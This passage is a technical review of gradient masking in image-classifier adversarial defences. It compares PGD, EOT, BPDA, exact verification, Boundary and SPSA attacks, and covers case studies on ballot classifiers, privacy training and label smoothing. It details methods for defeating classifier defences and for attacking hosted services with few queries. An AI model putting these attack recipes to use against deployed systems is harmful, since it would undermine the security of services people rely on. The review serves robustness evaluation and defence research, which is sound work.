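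PGD with ordinary cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.12% on the network that Croce and Hein had rescaled, and the rescaled loss reduced it to 40.12% with the same number of steps. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 models tested with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the rescaled loss lowered accuracy by only a further 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points. Yu and colleagues attribute these smaller gains to reduced numerical error too, but rescaling also changes how much weight each wrong class gets in the gradient. Running the original loss in double precision would distinguish between the two explanations.

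### Randomness

A random preprocessor can change the slope a lot while hardly changing the output. For example, it might add many tiny ripples and choose new ones on every run. Suppose the score's true slope is 20, and each run adds normally distributed noise to the measured slope, with mean 0 and standard deviation 200. The measured slope is negative whenever the noise falls below −20, which is 0.1 standard deviations below the mean. This happens 46% of the time, so a single run gives the correct sign only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

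When EOT averages $n$ independent runs, the standard deviation falls to $200/\sqrt{n}$, so the chance of a wrong sign is $\Phi(-0.1\sqrt{n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Samples averaged | Standard deviation of the mean | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 46% |
| 10 | 63 | 38% |
| 30 | 37 | 29% |
| 100 | 20 | 16% |
| 400 | 10 | 2.3% |

According to *Stochastic Security* (2020), evaluators typically average about 10 to 30 samples. With noise this strong, an average of that many samples would have the wrong sign about a third of the time.

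But PGD can also average out noise over its steps. With one sample per step, it moves in the right direction 54% of the time. After 10,000 very small steps, it has taken about 800 more steps in the right direction than in the wrong one, give or take 100. This takes the same amount of compute as 25 steps with 400 samples each. This averaging may help explain why *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* found that most such defences lack enough randomness to withstand even ordinary PGD.

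Averaging works well here because every run has nearly the same boundary. Suppose instead that the defence tosses a coin on each run and uses one of two scores:

$$s = -0.34 \pm 20(x-0.503).$$

The boundary is at 0.52 under one outcome and 0.486 under the other. Either way, an adversarial example lies 0.017 from the input at 0.503. But the average score is −0.34 everywhere, so its gradient is zero even with unlimited samples. The averaged cross-entropy loss also has a zero gradient at the input, though it rises on both sides. PGD with a random start therefore moves to one end of the permitted range, where the perturbed input fools the classifier on half of the runs, and no single input can fool it on both outcomes.

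An attacker who knows the coin toss in advance can succeed every time, but one who doesn't can succeed at most half the time. Whether the failed attacks count as evidence of robustness depends on what the attacker is allowed to know. Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know the distribution of the random choices but not their outcomes. Under that rule, averaging over the choices solves the attacker's problem correctly, so the attacks that still fail reflect real robustness.

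Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, define genuine robustness differently. They study purifiers that add random noise to a picture and then remove it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They count robustness as genuine only if it remains when the attacker and the test use the same noise, and they attribute the rest to masking. They consider EOT a kind of transfer attack, because it optimises against the average of many runs and is then tested on a single new one. The correlation between the EOT direction and the best direction for a given run was 0.17, compared with 0.08 between the directions for two different runs.

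If the loss is nearly linear and the perturbation budget is measured in $\ell_2$, a direction with correlation 0.17 achieves about 17% of the largest possible increase. More samples might raise the correlation, but they cannot raise it to 1 when different runs have different best directions. The gap between the achieved increase and the largest possible one therefore comes partly from too few samples and partly from the attacker not knowing the noise. Attributing the whole gap to masking seems too strong unless the attacker can learn or control the noise.

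Randomness also makes it harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded. *Stochastic Security* argues that the proper target is the expected classifier, $F(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(T(x))]$, where $T$ is the random transformation. $F$ is deterministic, so it has a single boundary. Suppose that $F$ labels a picture correctly but individual runs get it wrong 40% of the time. An evaluator who tests a single run has a 40% chance of counting the attack as successful, and one who tests after every step of a long attack will almost certainly do so. Measured robust accuracy can then fall below the robustness of $F$, which cannot happen with a deterministic model.

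### Long computation

If a preprocessor makes 100 passes and each pass multiplies small changes by 0.8, its derivative is $0.8^{100}$, or about $2\times10^{-10}$. If the factor is 1.2, the derivative is about $8\times10^7$.

These numbers alone would not stop PGD, because a slope of $2\times10^{-10}$ is still positive and single precision can store it. The product would not underflow to zero until about 460 passes. A product that grew instead would overflow to infinity after about 490.

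An exploding gradient usually causes trouble much earlier, because it is accurate only over a tiny distance. If the preprocessor's output has to stay between 0 and 1, a slope of $8\times10^7$ cannot continue for more than about $10^{-8}$. A typical PGD step of 2/255 is more than half a million times longer, so the gradient's sign may be correct at the starting point but irrelevant by the end of the step, as with the ripple.

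BPDA avoids the product by replacing the whole chain with an approximation. Athalye and colleagues also proposed a change of variable for defences that run an optimisation loop on each input. The attacker writes the input as $x=h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and produces only inputs that the loop leaves unchanged, so $g(h(z))=h(z)$. The model's output is then $f(h(z))$, and the attacker can search over $z$ without differentiating through the loop. The attack works only if some of those unchanged inputs lie within the budget and get the wrong label.

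### When a small gradient means real robustness

A factor of 0.8 may mean that the preprocessor really pulls different inputs closer together. If so, the boundary can move farther away, and the robustness is genuine.

Suppose each pass pulls the input towards 0.503 and leaves it at 0.8 of its previous distance from that point. After three passes, 0.512 of the original distance remains. The score's slope has fallen from 20 to 10.24, but its sign is still correct. The original boundary was 0.017 away, so an attacker now needs a change of $0.017/0.512$, or 0.033, to reach it. PGD fails because that exceeds the budget of 0.03, so no adversarial example exists within the budget.

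If we instead remove the preprocessor and multiply the score by 0.512, the slope is again 10.24 everywhere, but the boundary remains at 0.52 and PGD crosses it easily. The two models have identical score gradients at every input, but only the contracting model is robust, because its margin is 0.34 and the rescaled model's is 0.174. Dividing the margin by the slope gives the correct distance to the boundary for both models, 0.033 for the contracting model and 0.017 for the rescaled one.

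Liu and Wei use the same reasoning for diffusion purifiers with fixed noise. For a small change $\delta$,

$$g(x+\delta) \approx g(x) + J_g(x)\,\delta.$$

The paper calls $g(x)$, the purified version of the original picture, the anchor point. If the purifier's Jacobian shrinks changes to the picture, the ball of permitted changes maps to a smaller region around the anchor point, which is less likely to cross the classifier's boundary. The paper measures this shrinkage with a compression rate, which is the size of a change after purification divided by its size before, averaged over random directions.

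An attacker, however, does not choose directions at random. Suppose a purifier for CIFAR-10 pictures multiplies changes by 0.1 in 3,071 of the 3,072 directions and leaves them unchanged in the last. The root-mean-square compression rate over random directions is about 0.102, close to the 0.1 it would be if the purifier shrank changes in every direction. But if the unchanged direction leads to the decision boundary, the purifier adds no robustness against an $\ell_2$ attack.

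Contraction near the input is not enough for robustness either. A purifier that contracted all inputs on every pass would eventually send every picture to the same point, and the classifier would give them all the same label. A useful purifier has to keep the classes apart, so somewhere between them it must separate nearby inputs. Suppose that each pass pulls an input towards the nearer of two centres, at 0.48 and 0.55, again leaving 0.8 of the distance to it. After 100 passes, the input 0.503 ends up almost exactly at 0.48, in class A, and the score's slope is $4\times10^{-9}$. Any input above 0.515 ends up at 0.55, in class B, so the boundary is now only 0.012 from the input, closer than it was without the defence.

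Undefended networks can have very small gradients too. In experiments on such networks, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* found that the gradient of a cross-entropy loss averaged about $2^{-20}$ at the original picture and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, a ratio of about 500,000. If an attack adds this loss to a penalty on the size of the change, the gradient has to outweigh the penalty before the attack can change the picture. A weight on the loss that is large enough for the first step is then far too large later.

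PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget doesn't have this problem because it uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so multiplying each entry by a different positive number leaves its steps unchanged. An $\ell_2$ attack that divides the gradient by its length is unaffected by uniform scaling, but scaling that differs between entries can change the direction of its steps. A small gradient is therefore not proof of masking or of robustness.

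| Mechanism | What the attacker sees | What happens to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to steps | A zero gradient, undefined at the jumps | It stays put or moves by less than one step |
| Fine ripple | A large gradient that often has the wrong sign | It moves by no more than the ripple's height |
| Logits multiplied by a large number | A zero gradient, or one with a term missing | It does not move |
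| Random slope, nearly the same output | A noisy gradient that averaging can repair | It hardly moves |
| Different boundary on each run | An average gradient that may suit no single run | Each run has its own boundary |
| Many chained passes | A tiny, huge or infinite gradient | It may move closer, move away or stay put |
| Real contraction around the input | A smaller gradient with a useful direction | It moves away if the contraction covers the whole budget |

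## Checks against exact verification and attacks that use no gradient

Researchers can keep the model fixed and search for adversarial examples with a method that doesn't depend on the gradient. If this search finds examples that PGD missed, the model is less robust than it appeared under PGD. The difference must come from the search, because nothing else has changed.

### How a solver covers the whole ball

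A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU network fits this form because each ReLU is either on or off. Suppose a ReLU's input $s$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$ within the budget. Its output $y$ then satisfies

$$y \ge 0,\quad y \ge s,\quad y \le u a,\quad y \le s - l(1-a),\quad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

If the switch $a$ is 0, these constraints force $y=0$, and if it is 1, they force $y=s$. Adding the budget, and the condition that some wrong class outscores the correct one, gives a program whose solutions are the adversarial examples. The solver uses branch and bound. It first lets every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy. If this looser problem has no solution, there is no adversarial example. Otherwise, the solver sets one switch to 0 and then to 1, and repeats the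 process for each case. Every branch ends in a real adversarial example or a proof that it contains none.

The solver doesn't follow the slope of the loss, so a flat loss doesn't stop it. For the staircase classifier, it needs one whole-number variable $k$ to represent the step that the input is on. Class B requires $k$ to be at least 53, which the budget allows, so the solver returns an input just above 0.52.

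The number of ReLUs that can switch on or off determines how much computation exact verification takes. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, reduced this computation by first identifying the ReLUs that could not change state within the perturbation budget. One of their networks had 4,804 ReLUs, of which only 121 on average could switch. For more than 95% of test inputs, the solver finished without branching.

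### How many adversarial examples PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues compared their solver with PGD on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. For five combinations of network and budget, the solver decided all 10,000. The budgets are in $\ell_\infty$, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In the last column, a digit is breakable if the network labels it correctly but an adversarial example exists within the budget.

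| Training method | Budget | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Breakable digits that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 12% |
| For certification | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| For certification | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| For certification | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| For certification | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |

PGD overstated robustness by less than one percentage point at the smallest budget and by almost ten at the largest. The solver also found an adversarial example for every digit where PGD had found one.

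Masking may not be the cause of these misses. When Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable digits by the distance to their nearest adversarial example, PGD with one random start nearly always succeeded if that distance was small. Its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the budget. If the nearest adversarial example is barely inside the budget, the mislabelled part of the ball is probably small, and few starting points lead to it. PGD can then miss it even if the gradient is accurate everywhere. Exact verification therefore counts all of the attack's misses, and masking is only one possible cause of them.

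### How close gradient attacks come to the nearest adversarial example

Another test compares the distance to an attack's adversarial example with the smallest distance possible. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used ten MNIST digits and targeted the nine other labels for each, giving 90 cases. Each case started from an adversarial example found by Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. The researchers then used the Reluplex verifier to check repeatedly whether a closer one existed, until they knew the smallest distance to within 0.001.

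In $\ell_\infty$, the search finished in 38 of 90 cases for an ordinary network and 81 of 90 for an adversarially trained copy. For both networks, the nearest adversarial example in the finished cases was on average about 12% closer than the one the attack had found. The figure for the ordinary network is less reliable because more than half of its cases timed out, and those may have been the harder ones.

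Some errors were much larger than the average. In many cases, the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. In the most extreme cases, the gradient initially pointed away from the nearest example and towards a more distant one. A small step in the right direction was enough for the attack to find the nearest example, but random steps barely helped. So gradients can lead an attack in the wrong direction even on an ordinary, undefended network with 72 hidden units.

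The same experiment gives good evidence that adversarial training works. In the 35 cases where verification finished for both networks, training raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165. Masking can't explain the gain on these inputs, because the distances come from proofs. But in 7 of the 35 cases, the distance fell.

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) reports the most recent large comparison. They tested 18 small networks, nine on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10. A third had ordinary training, and the rest had one of two kinds of adversarial training. For each input, they ran six gradient attacks and a random-noise attack, kept the closest adversarial example, and compared its distance from the input with the exact minimum from Tjeng's solver. On average, the solver found the exact minimum for about 88% of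 the 2,241 digits and 84% of the 2,269 photographs.

The attacks overestimated the distance by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. The error was smaller than one step of the 255-step colour scale for 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images. These averages combine results from ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They are lower than the 12% that Carlini and colleagues found, probably in part because Marro and Lombardi kept the best of seven attacks.

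Gradient attacks therefore come close to the exact result on small networks with ordinary or adversarial training, so a very large gap between the two is suspicious in a defended model. But none of these studies verified a defence with obfuscated gradients, so they don't show how large the gap is for such defences.

### What limits exact verification

Marro and Lombardi's networks had at most about 80,000 weights, and the ordinary ones labelled only 48% to 56% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 107,496 ReLUs, and their solver ran out of time on 0.31% of inputs. But that network's training had made it easy to verify, and it mislabelled 73% of test images even without an attack.

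Verification time depends on how a network was trained as well as on its size. Two of their MNIST networks had the same 4,804-ReLU design, but the solver took 3.5 seconds per digit on the one trained for certification and 136 seconds on the adversarially trained one. The second took longer because 546 of its ReLUs could switch between active and inactive, compared with 121 in the first. Even with 20 minutes per digit, the solver left 3% of the digits undecided for the second network.

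Carlini and colleagues suggest testing a small version of a defence, reasoning that a defence that fails on a large dataset will probably fail on a small one too. That seems optimistic for MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so rounding every pixel to black or white can completely remove a small perturbation. Rounding gives much less protection on photographs, because they have many intermediate pixel values.

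A proof may also not hold for the network as people run it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows this with digit classifiers built to behave differently in different computing environments. One labels 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The verifiers tested on these networks did not cover every way of running them.

### Walking along the decision boundary

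Attacks that only query the model can test much larger networks. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the model already labels differently from the original, such as random noise. At each step, it moves the image randomly without changing its distance to the original, then moves it slightly towards the original. It keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. The attack shortens its random moves when far fewer than half of them keep the wrong label and lengthens them when half or more do. Over many steps, the image moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

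On undefended networks, this attack did about as well as the best gradient attacks. On CIFAR-10, its typical perturbation was slightly smaller than those of the three gradient attacks in the comparison, and on MNIST it was about 28% larger than Carlini and Wagner's. It needed far more computation. On one ImageNet network, it ran the model about 1.2 million times per image, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 runs and 16,000 gradient computations.

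Brendel and colleagues then attacked networks trained with defensive distillation, whose large logits make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. FGSM failed on these networks, but the Boundary Attack still found small perturbations. The paper reports squared distances, so the typical change in a pixel value is the square root of the reported distance.

| | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Increase |
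|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.060 | 0.065 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0024 | 0.0036 | 52% |

On MNIST, distillation therefore left the boundary about as close as before. Brendel and colleagues call the perturbation sizes for distilled and ordinary networks "fairly similar", but on CIFAR-10 they were 50% larger for the distilled network. Distillation may have moved the boundary a little, or the attack may have stopped further from the nearest point on it. Either way, the typical change to a colour value was less than one step out of 255, so distillation gave little practical protection.

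This comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of using gradients, because FGSM takes only one step and the Boundary Attack takes very many. Carlini and Wagner's attack is stronger evidence that distillation masks gradients, because it worked again once they rescaled the logits. The Boundary Attack adds independent evidence that adversarial examples existed, and it can find them without anyone first working out how the defence interferes with gradients.

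### Estimating a slope from two queries

To estimate a gradient from a model's scores, Uesato and colleagues used a method called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA. It moves every input value up or down by a distance $c$ at random, then makes the opposite move. If $v$ is the list of random signs, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{L(x+cv) - L(x-cv)}{2c}\,v.$$

This takes two queries, however many pixels the picture has. The attacker averages many such estimates and takes a step.

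In the staircase classifier, the gradient at 0.503 is zero. With $c=0.01$, the attacker compares the scores at 0.513 and 0.493, which are 0 and −0.4. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives 20, the slope of the classifier without the staircase. With the fine ripple, the estimate is also 20, because both queries land where the ripple is zero. But with $c=0.001$, both queries land on the same step of the staircase and the estimate is zero, so $c$ has to be large enough to reach beyond the feature that hides the slope.

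Uesato and colleagues used gradient-free attacks to reduce the accuracy of several recently published defences to nearly zero. The defences were unchanged, so their earlier scores had been high because the original attacks were weak.

The estimates are noisy, though. Each entry of $\hat g$ is the true entry plus a random mixture of all the others. If the 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image are about equal in size, the noise in one estimate of an entry is about 55 times as large as the true entry. Averaging about 3,000 pairs of queries reduces the noise to the size of the entry. An attack can succeed with less accurate steps, but it may still need many thousands of queries.

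Gradient masking can also make estimated gradients useless. If saturation rounds the loss to zero at both query points, the estimate is zero. Brendel and colleagues note that some robust training methods create a sharp-edged plateau around each input, where numerical estimates also fail to recover the slope. The Boundary Attack can get past such a plateau because it starts on the other side of the decision boundary.

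### Vulnerable models that defeat both kinds of attack

Like a failed gradient attack, a failed gradient-free attack does not prove that a model is robust. *SoundnessBench* built networks with a known adversarial example planted near each of 260 inputs, then attacked them with AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free query attack, and with PGD using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. Neither found any adversarial example near 206 of these inputs.

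The planted examples are hard to find partly because each one lies near a corner of the permitted ball, with every input value moved up or down at random by at least 98% of the budget. For an input with 75 values, the ball has $2^{75}$ corners. In the two networks checked, which had budgets of 0.5 and 0.2, the planted examples were on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the decision boundary, respectively. They seem to lie in tiny misclassified regions, and training had taught the network to correctly label the other points that PGD reached.

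Most verifiers did not find the planted adversarial examples within 100 seconds either, and some wrongly certified the inputs as robust. A 2023 version of the verifier Marabou wrongly certified 19 of 20 inputs for one type of network. These networks are artificial, so the results don't show how often trained models have hidden adversarial examples.

### Attacks on hosted classifiers

An attacker can also use gradients from a different model, as Papernot and colleagues did with the substitute they trained to attack MetaMind's network. They attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google in the same way. With only 800 queries to each, they produced images that Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%.

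Masking doesn't stop this attack, because the substitute has its own gradients. It learns only where the target's labels change, so flat scores between those changes don't affect it. The services were not known to mask their gradients, but an outside attacker can no more use a private gradient than one that is zero.

A failed transfer attack is weaker evidence, since the substitute may be a poor copy of the model. Brendel and colleagues observed that attacks with substitutes trained on synthetic data worked well on MNIST, where examples of a class look alike, but that no one had yet shown them to work on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

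The Boundary Attack was tested on two Clarifai services, one that recognised brands and one that recognised celebrities, using only the top label each returned. Some pictures needed a perturbation only as large as those for ordinary ImageNet networks, but most needed a much larger one, which sometimes left slightly visible noise. Clarifai's models were harder to attack, but the experiment can't show whether they were more robust or whether the attack just had more trouble finding small perturbations.

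### Masking as a cost to the attacker

Few real attackers can send a million queries for each picture, because a service may charge for queries, limit them or detect a suspicious pattern. Masking that only slows an attack could therefore have some practical value, even if the adversarial examples all remain.

The Gradient Confusion Defense, from *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026), leaves the classifier unchanged but alters the probabilities it returns. It chooses new probabilities whose slope points away from the direction an attacker wants. The most likely label always stays the same, so the defence cannot change worst-case robustness.

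The defence nevertheless stopped many attacks limited to 1,000 queries per picture. On a CIFAR-10 network, it cut the success rate of the Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, from 99.38% to 30.71% in $\ell_\infty$ and from 87.76% to 4.15% in $\ell_2$. The successful $\ell_\infty$ attacks needed 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without the defence. So the attack either worked almost at once or got stuck, and a few thousand more queries might not have helped much.

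The proposed explanation is less certain than the effect. Over 100 steps on ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction given by the altered scores differed from the true one by only about 25° to 28° on average. A small step 27° away from the best direction still gains 89% as much as a step in that direction. The attack takes large steps, however, so local angles may be a poor guide to how the altered scores affect it. Javeri and colleagues accept that the angles don't establish the cause.

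Their tests with adaptive attacks are also fairly weak. One attack averaged ten responses to each input, which does not help against a defence that always gives the same response. The other reversed direction when progress stalled. The better one succeeded on 30.12% of ImageNet pictures for a vision transformer, a type of image network. The unmodified Square Attack had succeeded on 33.83% for the same network in $\ell_\infty$, so if the adaptive versions used that norm, neither improved on it.

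The defence covers only attacks that use scores, which Javeri and colleagues chose because they usually need fewer queries than attacks that use labels. But an attacker who ignores the scores gets the same labels as without the defence. Papernot's 800 queries would also have fitted within the 1,000-query limit, at least for a simple digit classifier.

A service could also hide its scores by returning only labels, so this defence is mainly useful where customers need the probabilities, but it alters the probabilities they receive. On ImageNet, the absolute changes added up to 0.58 on average, so the defence moved about 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others. It also made each prediction about 15% slower because it has to compute the network's Jacobian.

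## Masking that arises by accident in trained networks

Some networks have useless gradients even though nobody designed them to resist attacks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* describes an extreme case. A ballot-counting machine must decide whether the voter has filled in each bubble. The researchers trained six ordinary models to do this from 40-by-50-pixel images, without adding any defence, and then attacked them. As far as they know, no real voting machine uses these models.

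### Ballot classifiers with complete confidence

One of the six was ResNet-20, a standard 20-layer image network. After training on clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles, it labelled 99.98% of new ones correctly. The researchers ran PGD on 1,000 bubbles, and the first gradient was exactly zero for all of them. The network gave the correct class a probability of 1 and the other class 0.

Training makes this more likely. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the other widens, so on an easy task the gap can keep growing long after the labels are right. The study compares two similar marks. The first had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, which give the wrong class a probability of about $3\times10^{-43}$. That is below $1.2\times10^{-38}$, the smallest positive number that single precision stores with full accuracy, and the computed probability was zero. The gradient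 was therefore zero at every pixel. The second had logits of 18.5 and −18.1 and kept a nonzero gradient.

Some networks also trained on ambiguous marks. The table shows the percentage of bubbles that three of the networks still labelled correctly under AutoAttack's self-tuning version of PGD, with each of two losses.

| Network and training pictures | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
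| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| | Logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 100 | 49.2 | 0 | 45.3 |
| | Logit difference | 100 | 49.5 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, clear marks only | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Logit difference | 100 | 99.5 | 50.0 | 0 |

With a budget of 255/255, an attacker can turn a filled bubble into a blank one, so the true robustness is zero. Yet all three networks kept high scores when the attack used cross-entropy. The score of VGG-16, a larger image network, rose from 0 to 45.3% when the budget grew from 64/255 to 255/255, although the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does. The study attributes this to unreliable gradients. The attack's first steps also grow with the budget, which probably contributes because a large step can move an image directly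 into another saturated region.

Oddly, plain PGD left the first ResNet-20 at 16.6% accuracy for every budget from 4/255 to 255/255. In a separate sample of 1,000 bubbles, a similar share (17.9%) had a zero first gradient on this network, so the surviving pictures were probably ones that the attack never changed.

To fix the attack, the researchers adapted Croce and Hein's DLR loss. Its denominator needs a third logit, which a two-class network doesn't have, so they kept only the numerator, the wrong logit minus the correct one. With a budget of 4/255, the revised attack cut the first ResNet-20's accuracy from 16.8% to 0. But the ResNet-20 trained only on clear marks still scored 92.1% with a budget of 32/255, even though all its first gradients had been zero under cross-entropy. Judging by the revised attack, masking may have hidden little or no weakness at small budgets in this network.

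The study describes this as the first known case of masking in classifiers without a defence. That claim seems too strong, since earlier work had found masking in networks trained for privacy and in an ordinary network trained with clipped updates.

### Saturated sigmoid networks

Saturation was a side effect in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, but Nayebi and Ganguli produced it deliberately in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017), expecting it to make networks robust. Parts of a biological neuron behave like switches, and they thought this might stop many tiny input changes from adding up to a large one. To imitate this, they added a training penalty that pushed each unit towards the flat parts of its response curve. For a sigmoid unit, these are the two ends of the curve, where the output is close to 0 or 1.

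On handwritten digits, with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.25, FGSM reduced an ordinary sigmoid network's accuracy to 0%, but the saturated version kept 94.43%. An adversarially trained network kept only 81.71%. Nayebi and Ganguli also measured how fast the output probabilities changed as the input moved, and found that they changed very little in the saturated networks. They took this as part of the explanation for the robustness. But saturation flattens the probabilities whether or not the decision boundary has moved, so the flatness is equally consistent with masking.

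Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained similar networks and examined the gradients. For 97.9% of the images, every gradient entry was exactly zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged. On the remaining images, FGSM succeeded 62% of the time.

Brendel and Bethge then made the sigmoids less steep, only while computing the gradient, and tested the resulting images on the original saturated network. Its accuracy was 96.6% under ordinary FGSM but 1.7% on these images. In a ReLU network, the final conversion to probabilities had saturated, and scaling down the last layer's outputs reduced accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%. Both modified attacks still took only one step, so extra computation can't explain the drops. They didn't have the original code, and they conceded that the first networks might have differed from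 theirs.

### Training for privacy

Differentially private training limits how much a trained network can reveal about any one training example. The usual method, DP-SGD, computes each example's gradient with respect to the weights and shrinks any gradient longer than a clipping bound $C$. It then adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ before updating the weights. This noise is added only during training, so the trained network is deterministic.

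Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, re-examined a claim by Tursynbek and colleagues that some privacy settings also made networks more robust. They trained two small network architectures on handwritten digits. In one, PGD stopped improving after about ten steps when the noise level $\sigma$ was 2 or 3 and the clipping norm $C$ was 10. They also found gradient masking at $\sigma=2$ with $C$ between 5 and 7.

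The table gives results for this design. The Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, had an $\ell_2$ budget of 1. The last column gives the $\ell_2$ change that Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack needed to succeed every time.

| Training | PGD stalled below 100% success | Boundary Attack success | Change needed by Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No | 19.1% | 1.20 |
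| $\sigma=1.3$, $C=1$ | No | 21.6% | 1.37 |
| $\sigma=2$, $C=10$ | Yes | 98.3% | 0.29 |
| $\sigma=3$, $C=10$ | Yes | 93.6% | 0.50 |
| $\sigma=2$, $C=5$ | Yes | 95.3% | 1.34 |
| $\sigma=2$, $C=7$ | Yes | 82.7% | 1.82 |

The networks on which PGD stalled were far easier to fool than the ordinary one. Against the Boundary Attack, the network trained without privacy had a robust accuracy of 80.9%, while the one trained with $\sigma=2$ and $C=10$ had 1.7%.

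The last two rows show that using a second gradient attack as a check can mislead. The Boundary Attack shows that privacy reduced robustness, but Carlini and Wagner's attack would suggest an improvement because, although it succeeded every time, it needed larger changes than on the ordinary network. Most internal gradients in the private networks were zero and the rest were extremely large, so the gradient attack probably found adversarial examples much farther away than necessary.

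The total amount of noise does not fully explain the masking. PGD stalled with $\sigma=2$ and $C=5$, where the noise has a standard deviation of 10, but kept working with $\sigma=1.3$ and $C=10$, where the standard deviation is 13. The network's design also matters, since PGD did not stall on the other network, a version of LeNet, at any setting in the main comparison. With $\sigma=3$ and $C=10$, the Boundary Attack still fooled LeNet 91.5% of the time, so heavy noise made both designs vulnerable but masked the gradients of only one.

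Mild settings did no clear harm. With $\sigma=1.3$ and $C=1$, the first design was slightly easier to fool than the ordinary network at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 but harder to fool at a budget of 2. At the larger budget, attacks succeeded 70.9% of the time against the first design and 83.2% against the ordinary network.

### Two terms that pull in opposite directions

A gradient can also lead an attack in the wrong direction even when it is nonzero and numerically correct. Many attacks try to increase the margin loss, $z_r - z_y$, where $z_y$ is the correct class's logit and $z_r$ is the highest logit among the other classes. Raising $z_r$ and lowering $z_y$ both increase this loss, but they can require opposite changes to a pixel. When they do, the attack follows the term with the larger gradient, even if that direction never leads to a change of class.

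*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a single input that starts at 0 and can move by up to 2 in either direction. The correct class's logit falls steeply to the right, so the attack moves the input to +2, where that logit is still the higher one. The rival logit rises more gently to the left, and at −2 it is higher than the correct one.

One cause is label smoothing, a common technique that trains the network to give some probability to every wrong class. This pushes the wrong classes' logits towards equality and shrinks their gradients, so the correct class's term dominates. Ma and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network with and without smoothing. They attacked both versions with a method they call margin decomposition, which spends its first 20 steps on one of the margin's two terms and the next 80 on the full margin, switching to the other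 term at each restart. The table shows robust accuracy with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

| Training | FGSM | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.41% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, smoothed labels | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 56.88% | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, smoothed labels | 59.10% | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing raised the adversarially trained model's accuracy under PGD by almost six percentage points but did not improve it under the better attack. This is good evidence about the cause of the masking, because only the labels changed.

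Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, two variants of adversarial training, both use softened labels. Feature Scatter's accuracy fell from 69.35% under PGD to 42.16% under margin decomposition, and Adversarial Interpolation's fell from 73.05% to 45.07%. Margin decomposition also starts with much larger steps than PGD, which could account for part of these drops. But in a simpler test, Ma and colleagues kept PGD's steps the same and raised only the rival logit, which worked better against both defences than attacking the full margin.

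AutoAttack lowered the two defences' accuracy further, to 36.65% and 36.46%, below the 44.45% of standard adversarial training. Both had scored far above standard adversarial training under PGD. They still have some real robustness, since an ordinary network scores zero even under plain PGD.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* also flagged both defences, using a different sample of pictures. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy under PGD by only 6 points for Feature Scatter and 3.5 for Adversarial Interpolation, while nine other published defences lost at least 26 points. But SPSA, the query attack that estimates gradients from scores, did almost no better than PGD. It left Feature Scatter at 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.5% under PGD and 39.0% under AutoAttack. This makes sense if the gradient is accurate but leads the attack the wrong way, because an accurate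 estimate would do the same.

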